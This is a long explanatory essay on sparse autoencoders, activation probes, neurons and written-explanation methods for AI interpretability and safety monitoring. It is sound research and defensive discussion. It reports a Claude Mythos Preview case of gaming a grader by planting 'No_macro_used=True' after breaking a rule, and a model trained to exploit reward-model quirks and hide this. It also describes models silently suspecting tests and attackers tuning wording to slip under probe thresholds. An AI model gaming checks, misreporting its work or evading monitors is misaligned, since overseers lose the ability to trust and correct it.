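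Anthropic also uses a probe as a first check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's raw activations throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

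Anthropic tested the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage for a closer check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across all the target questions.

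Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on the probe, had also led one of the two teams that found readable latents in language models in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biological misuse. But the later probe reads every layer at once, and its performance fell whenever the team used fewer layers. An SAE probe would need dictionaries for many layers to do the same.

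Anthropic has since extended its live monitoring to cyberattacks. Cyber Security News reported six new probes for Claude Opus 4.6, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would use probes to flag misuse in real time. Neither report says whether these probes read raw activations or latents. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model's probes to the Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that they read raw activations. If so, Anthropic used latents to look for unexpected problems in Mythos Preview before release, and probes on raw activations to watch for known kinds of misuse afterwards.

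Anthropic nearly deployed steering in a commercial Claude model in June 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, the company announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and steer Fable 5 without telling users, to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI. After strong objections, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens. Steering can use any direction in the activations, so the original plan need not have involved a sparse autoencoder.

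## What production use requires

To use a sparse autoencoder in a product, a developer needs access to the model's activations, a dictionary that fits the exact model deployed, and evidence that the chosen latents work on real traffic. A text classifier needs only evidence that it works on real traffic. How hard it is to get the activations and the dictionary depends mostly on the model's size and who runs it.

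### Access to activations

A company that uses a closed model through an API usually receives only text, so it can't run a sparse autoencoder on that model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool for running probes on live models and notes that text classifiers don't have this limitation. Rakuten worked around the limitation by having a second, open model read the same messages. This approach can detect content in the messages, but it can't show what the closed model is computing or steer that model.

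Even with the weights, fast serving engines such as vLLM make monitoring harder because they mix tokens from many users' requests in one table and rearrange it at every step, so a monitor has to work out which row belongs to which request. In vLLM's version of Llama, the monitor also has to add two parts to get the full residual stream, because each layer passes on its MLP output and the rest of the stream separately and the next layer adds them. If a program read only the MLP output, an encoder would still turn it into a plausible list of latents, with no error message. Khatri's tool adds the two parts, and its tests check that the result matches a simpler implementation of the model to within 0.1%.

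According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), interpretability and steering have been largely incompatible with realistic serving of models above 10 billion parameters, which run on several processors at once. The tools are improving. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that saves activations and can steer individual requests, and *EasySteer* (2025) can load latents from Neuronpedia. But Khatri's vLLM support is still experimental, and Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single process. A team with a modest-sized open model can meet this requirement today, but a team with a very large model will probably have to write some of the software itself.

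### Running cost

The encoder of a small dictionary adds little computation. With 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 latents, it has about 134 million weights. It does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 0.27 billion operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion operations per token, so the encoder adds less than 2%. Its weights take up about 0.27 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

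The largest dictionaries require too much computation and memory for production use. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million latents. If the activations have 10,000 dimensions (an assumption, since OpenAI has not published the figure), the encoder alone would have 160 billion weights. It would need 320 billion operations per token and 320 gigabytes of memory, which would fill four 80-gigabyte processors.

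Sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip zeros, reduce the decoder's computation but not the encoder's. If 32 latents are active, the decoder needs only 32 of its 16 million columns. The encoder can't skip latents in the same way, because it has to compute their values before it's clear which are zero. A smaller dictionary reduces computation in both but leaves out more of the rare concepts.

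A detector can save much more by computing only the latents it uses. Fifty latents in the small dictionary need about 205,000 weights, the same as fifty linear probes. This works directly with ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, but a TopK autoencoder first has to switch to a fixed threshold. Each selected latent is then a linear probe with a threshold and a direction taken from the dictionary.

Moving activations can slow a system more than the arithmetic does. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that copies activations into a buffer on the graphics processor and exports them in the background. The library slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. With the vLLM Hook plug-in, which pauses the model for each copy, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to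 appear, even at one request per second. These live tests exported the activations of every layer. A sparse autoencoder that reads one layer and runs on the same processor as the model needs to export only a few latents.

Checking every token before the model writes the next one also takes time. *ADTGuard* (2026), which describes a different kind of safety monitor, reports a delay of about 2.3 milliseconds per token. This lengthened a 1,024-token reply by 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

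Developers can avoid the delay by running the monitor in the background, but then it may fall behind. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. In the background, the probe missed about half the activations. When the model had to wait for it, throughput fell by 53%. The model was GPT-2 on a laptop, and Khatri gives no overhead figures for graphics processors. In vLLM, waiting for a probe on one request also holds up every other request in the same batch.

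### Collecting activations from a very large model

A company whose model has no public dictionary has to train one, which starts with collecting activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a rate Goodfire gives for a naive approach, collecting them would take about 347 days.

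Goodfire modified SGLang, another serving engine. The model only had to read existing text, which is much faster than generating it because the engine can process many tokens in parallel. Eight processors shared the work of each layer, so Goodfire copied the residual stream after they had combined their partial results. The copy went first to a buffer on the graphics processor. One background thread then moved it to ordinary memory, and another sorted the mixed tokens back into documents and wrote them to disk.

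Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups needed about six hours, or roughly 480 processor-hours. The compressed data came to about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Saving 60 layers the same way would take about 2,000 terabytes.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on this data and used it to steer the model's written reasoning in real time. Collecting activations from at least one layer is therefore feasible even for a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire showed examples of latents and steering but gave no reconstruction or detection scores, so its account doesn't show whether 3 billion tokens were enough for a dependable dictionary.

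### Keeping the dictionary valid

After someone trains a dictionary for a model, companies often fine-tune the model, prune it (remove some of its weights) or quantise it (store its weights with fewer bits). Any of these changes can alter the latents without visibly harming the model.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared each fine-tuned model with the original using a fixed Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. At layer 22, the similarity of the dictionary's latents fell to 0.557 after training on 2,000 examples of logical inference, and to about 0.71 after the same amount of training on maths or safety. Training on just 50 examples of tool calls lowered it to 0.873. The latents changed less in earlier layers.

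A cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a component of 0.28 at right angles to the original direction, which is enough to push many weak latents across their thresholds. Some of these changes may be correct, since fine-tuning is supposed to change what the model does, but a detector's old threshold could be wrong either way. Google's and Fudan's earlier dictionaries mostly reconstructed the activations of chat versions well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual latents behave as before.

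Pruning experiments show this difference. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested a Google dictionary on Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the weights. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, raised the unexplained variance from 1.1% to 7.7%. Wanda, which also accounts for how active each weight's input usually is, raised it only to 2.4%. The study concluded that people who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries.

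Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, checked whether the latents still worked in two of SAEBench's practical tests. These are their averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with half of the weights removed, where higher is better:

| Pruning method | Variance explained | Removing a false cue | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
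| Magnitude | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Wanda reduced the variance explained by only 3%, but the targeted-deletion score by 28%. Gupte and colleagues say that losses on the practical tests stay within 15 to 25% for Wanda and SparseGPT, but their own averages for these layers are 21 to 39%. A company that prunes its model should therefore repeat the practical tests, whichever method it uses.

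*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests how quantisation affects latents by rounding the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer bits and running the same text through the original and rounded versions. A latent counted as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99.1% of latents survived. The share fell to 81.3% at 7 bits, 51.3% at 6 and 12.4% at 4. None of the latents that failed to survive at 6 bits had a correlation below 0.5, so they had become less accurate but were not lost. Also at 6 bits, 92% of latents in the quarter with the highest peak values survived, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest.

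The model's perplexity improved at 7 bits, so it didn't reveal that nearly a fifth of the latents had degraded. Duan's perplexity figures are a little odd, since the unrounded model scored 459 by one method and 46 by another, but perplexity improved by both. The experiment used simple rounding, and the more careful methods that companies often use may preserve more latents.

A model trained from scratch needs a new dictionary, because its directions need not correspond to those of its predecessor. The numbers and labels of the old latents no longer apply. Even a second dictionary for the same model can have substantially different latents, so each detector built on the first would need to be rebuilt and tested again.

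### Reliable labels and thresholds

Latents with nearly identical labels can have different effects. In May 2026 Anthropic described two latents that both responded to the word "green" and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent fed into latents for the numerical codes of colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about green's code.

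The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent could steer the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, barely better than guessing. Adding the tokens each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and preliminary, but it suggests that the usual labels are a poor guide to which latent will steer a model.

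A harmless change in how a request is presented can move a latent across the detection threshold. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts without changing what they asked. In all 27 dictionaries, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper shifted the latents more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. Safety classifiers built on latents sometimes failed on the altered prompts. Products add instructions, conversation history and retrieved documents to nearly every request, so developers should set thresholds using complete prompts from the product.

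Absorption also causes a latent to miss cases, which the developer cannot find by reading its alerts. To find them, the developer needs positive examples collected without using the latent. Combining several latents may help. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that combines safety-related latents from public dictionaries into a risk score as the model generates text. The monitor needs no training data labelled token by token, and the paper reports that it works across several models and dictionaries. A developer would still need labelled examples to measure how much it misses.

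Deliberate attacks are harder to plan for than ordinary variation. An attacker who can send many requests and see which ones get through can search for wording that keeps the score below the threshold. A public dictionary makes this easier, because attackers can run the same latents on their own computers. Latents offer no obvious protection, because they are calculated from the same activations that raw probes use. Khatri says it is unknown how well activation probes withstand attackers, and advises against using one as the only safety control.

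### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are correct.

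In general, if p is the share of harmful requests, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

For half of the alerts in this example to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.01%. Adding a second check with the same error rates would also make about half of the alerts correct, while still catching 98 of the 100 harmful requests. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is too optimistic for two detectors that use the same activations.

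Checking every token gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens and its errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies will trigger at least one alert. AUC doesn't measure this per-reply rate, so developers should compare detectors at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

### Steering creates a new model to test

Some kinds of steering don't require running a sparse autoencoder in the deployed product. Adding a fixed amount Δ to the code always adds the same vector, DΔ, to the activation, so a developer can calculate that vector once and apply it with almost no extra computation. Holding a latent at a set value requires computing its current activation while the product is running, because the size of the change depends on how active the latent already is.

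In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used a fixed edit of this kind to make models resist jailbreaks. They compared latents on the same harmful words with and without a surrounding jailbreak, and kept the latents that shifted consistently. They tested the edit on four chat models against thirteen attacks. On all four models, it balanced safety and general ability better than difference-in-means did on raw activations.

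AxBench had found the opposite. Assogba and colleagues point out that earlier studies changed only a few latents and may have relied too much on automatic labels, whereas good protection often took tens or hundreds of latents. The product would still only add one vector to the raw activations, but the dictionary helped find a better vector.

The main side effect was that models followed instructions less well as the protection became stronger. Their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning mostly held up, although earlier work on strengthening refusal latents had found substantial losses in these abilities. Weakening a latent may do less harm than removing it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing latents gave more precise control over concepts than partly suppressing the model's own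 neurons.

A fixed edit affects every request, including those unrelated to its purpose. The developer should therefore repeat all the tests that the original model had to pass, including those for refusals, long conversations and every supported language. Each steering strength needs its own tests because the effect can reverse as the strength increases, as it sometimes did in Claude Mythos Preview.

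### An acceptance test

A developer can find out whether a sparse autoencoder is worth deploying as a detector by comparing it with simpler methods on the same task:

1. Before looking at any latents, write down what the detector should catch, how common it is, how many false alarms reviewers can handle, and how much delay is acceptable.
2. Collect test examples without using the latents, from real traffic if privacy rules allow. With 1,000 harmful examples, the margin of error on a 99% catch rate is about 0.6 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the detector needs to get through about 30,000 harmless examples without an alert.
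3. Train three detectors on the same separate set of examples: an SAE probe, a plain probe on raw activations, and a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Let both probes read the same tokens, and spend equal effort tuning all three.
4. Set each threshold on validation data and then leave it alone. On the test data, compare how many harmful examples each detector catches at the same false-alarm rate. Report the results separately for each language, prompt format and length.
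5. Repeat the comparison with harmless changes of format, and with examples from testers who know about the detector and are trying to get past it.
6. Run all three with the exact model that will go into service, after any pruning or quantisation. Confirm that the live system produces the same activations as the training software, and measure delay at peak load.
7. Let the detectors score live traffic for several weeks without acting on it. Have people review the alerts, and insert known harmful examples to check that the system still catches them. Random samples of unflagged traffic won't show this. In the example above, a detector with a 99% catch rate misses only one harmful request in a million.

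The SAE probe passes if it catches more than both baselines by a margin larger than the uncertainty, at an acceptable cost. If it only ties with the plain probe, the remaining reason to choose it is that people can inspect its latents. A team can test that benefit by giving reviewers a set of the detector's mistakes and seeing whether the latents' labels help them find the causes faster. If they don't, the plain probe is the better choice because it has no dictionary to maintain. Any change to the model, the prompt template or the way the weights are stored means running steps 4 to 6 again.

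## Neurons and written explanations as alternatives, 2026

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers have to train, test and often replace when the first model changes, while neurons are already part of the first model. Researchers accepted the extra work because neurons seemed impossible to interpret, and in Anthropic's 2023 interpretability ratings the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons with better tools and found them much easier to understand. Anthropic also developed a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences rather than as a list of units.

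### Where to count neurons

Most current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than the ReLU kind. It takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned directions. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron adds h times a fixed vector w to the stream. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, h is about 5.3. If u · x is −3 instead, h is about −5.3, and the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and often study them separately.

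The MLP's activations are the values of h for all the neurons in a layer, and its output is the sum of the vectors those neurons add. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer has 14,336 neurons but its output has only 4,096 coordinates. If a behaviour depends on a single neuron, counting output coordinates gives thousands of important units instead of the one found by counting activations, because the neuron's vector w has a component along nearly all the coordinates. Earlier circuit studies had used output coordinates as their "neurons", including the comparison in which about 1,500 of them preserved only half of a behaviour.

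*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University, repeated the subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using both activations and outputs. The circuits found with activations were about 100 times smaller than those found with outputs, which removed much of the gap between neurons and Llama Scope's latents.

A better estimate of each neuron's importance, called RelP, removed the rest. The earlier estimate averaged slopes from ten points. RelP needs only one backward pass because it replaces each non-linear step with a linear step that gives the same result on the input being studied. For SiLU, it treats the fraction of the signal that gets through as a constant. The final test still uses the unmodified model.

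That test measures a circuit's faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the gap falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If fixing only the neurons outside the circuit leaves a gap of 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If fixing only those inside it leaves a gap of 0.2, completeness is 0.05, where 0 is best. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both. The team also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, much like the Texas latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changed the model's answer by steering them. Neuron circuits have no error nodes because they consist of the model's own neurons.

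But a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are readable, because a neuron can help with verb endings in these sentences and do something unrelated elsewhere. The sentences also follow four simple templates.

### A new reading of old evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the much broader claim that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons from the start. Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

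InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, compounded by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

The most interesting experiment varied the model's size over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small model had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts that the smallest versions would instead have the most confusing neurons, because a network packs unrelated features together when it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, as the toy models of 2022 did. The experiment tested this prediction only in image models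 and relied on Cammarata's own judgement of what is readable.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

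Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with a narrow pattern during training and extends it to neighbouring ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. The idea is plausible, but it gives raters a lot of freedom to call inputs related, since a patient person can find a chain of associations between most pairs. Watching the neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is a better check than inventing the chain afterwards.

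The essay is framed as a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that it interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

### Testing neurons in a larger study

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. When the team kept the 320 strongest on each token, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

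Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes". This method tests whether the network uses the neuron in the same way each time, rather than whether the activating passages look alike. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were still polysemantic.

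AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The alternative was random text, which is much easier to rule out than a near miss.
- A simulation used them to fill in the activations of a deleted neuron. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
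- The agents wrote new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The last two tests are stronger evidence than the first. A description that only picked out the right general topic could do well against random text, but would not restore the model's predictions token by token. The results apply mainly to strong activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activity was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions were less precise in between.

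### A smaller share of a larger number

The figure of 320 neurons came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting the neurons each model needed per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

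| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. A sparse autoencoder for one of those layers would typically have tens or hundreds of active latents. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the autoencoder reaches its lower number by discarding part of the activation. But 286,000 neurons are too many for a person to read for one token, so anyone who studies neurons will have to select a few with a method like RelP and accept that the rest also contribute something.

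inneratom-ai also found a gap in the original measurement. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it intact. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A fairer ranking of all the neurons together brought this down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

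The study measured how many neurons matter, not what they mean, so its results do not contradict the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Its announced next step was a labelling study.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asked which texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is supposed to explain surprising behaviour, so its methods should work on unusual inputs such as jailbreaks, nonsense, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages may fail on the prompts that safety researchers care about. The same objection applies to labels for latents.

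Finding readable neurons does not rule out superposition. Bricken and colleagues had already shown that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the layer has room for both without overlap.

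Even if every neuron had one clear job, the directions in the residual stream would still overlap. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in its 32 layers, and all of them write into a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Researchers might still need a dictionary to separate the directions in an activation taken from the stream. The 2026 results therefore challenge the belief that neurons are unreadable much more than the idea that the residual stream holds more features than dimensions.

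### What a neuron adds

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme studied neurons by their outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the residual stream, although its inputs alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. An automatic description based on the activating text did not mention the name.

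Shone and Dunlap read output vectors using the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each number in a later activation changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. The slopes vary from token to token, so the lens averages the tables from many positions. Multiplying a vector by the average table estimates its usual effect later in the model, which the lens presents as a list of tokens. Some positions add mostly noise to the average. In October, Anthropic reported an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

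With this tool, the two researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change a lot of them to make the model get one fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, and a person could follow what each contributed.

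The 1% figure concerns only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron with unrelated positive and negative poles could still pass. It also depends on the lens, which uses average slopes and single tokens and may describe some vectors poorly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. They chose neurons without labelled examples, by reading the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and the results of the lens. In detection, these neurons generally beat searches by keyword or similarity but usually did worse than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Latents had shown a similar weakness in detection, but had often steered badly too. In *CLaS-Bench*, neurons had already beaten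 latents by a wide margin at controlling the language of a model's answer.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so the auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model without a dictionary that fits both models. The researchers used the same approach on models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

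### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers who use neurons or latents have a long list of units to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that produces written explanations directly. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a paragraph of English. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had used the method before the paper appeared.

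It uses two models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one where the original activation came from.

If h is the original activation and h_hat is the reconstruction, both models train to reduce

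loss = ‖h − h_hat‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, because its output can be adjusted directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which can't be adjusted this way, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could end up using a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style. The summaries alone explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80%. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained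 at least 65%, though on a different model and without the same scaling of activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Audits with written explanations

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any obvious clue in the text. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In a transcript from Mythos Preview, the model broke a rule against using macros and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The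 descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The team also used the method to look for models that suspect a test without saying so. They took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards awareness of a test raised it. These changes suggest the measure tracks something real, but the absolute rate means little. On a blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than simply reading the model's own words did.

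For a harder test, the team returned to the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. That model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. It then learned to exploit 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved strangely.

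With written explanations, the agent could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any conditions. They revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. Both tools had trained only on generic text. This is a realistic condition, but a hard one for a sparse autoencoder, which can't easily learn a concept missing from its training text.

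The verbalizer had a large advantage in the comparison because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents. When it named the fictional study, it may have been drawing partly on that knowledge and not only on the activation. An auditor may not mind, as long as the clue is right. The result also depended on the choice of layer. The team used a layer where earlier research had found the relevant concept, and a version trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

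### Plausible but false text

Verbalizers often produce false claims, and training did not make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a reference to a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual sentences.

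These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text itself. A claim that the model "suspects a test" can't be checked this way, though it is worded just as confidently. A latent's label can be wrong, but it stays the same across passages and can be tested in advance. A verbalizer writes a new explanation each time, so each important claim needs to be confirmed separately.

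In one test, the team took a description of Opus 4.6's activations from a point where the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and replaced the rabbit with a mouse. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team steered the model along the difference. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a scoring rule made the model more likely to stop pursuing the reward. This is better evidence than the "mouse" edit, because the change was not meant to make the model write the new word.

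The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 500-token reply could require generating nearly 250,000 tokens of text, while a sparse autoencoder needs only a small calculation per token. Written explanations are therefore much better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts than to monitoring every conversation.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original programme. The team had mainly aimed to eventually understand models completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had explained a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic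 Vision for Interpretability*.

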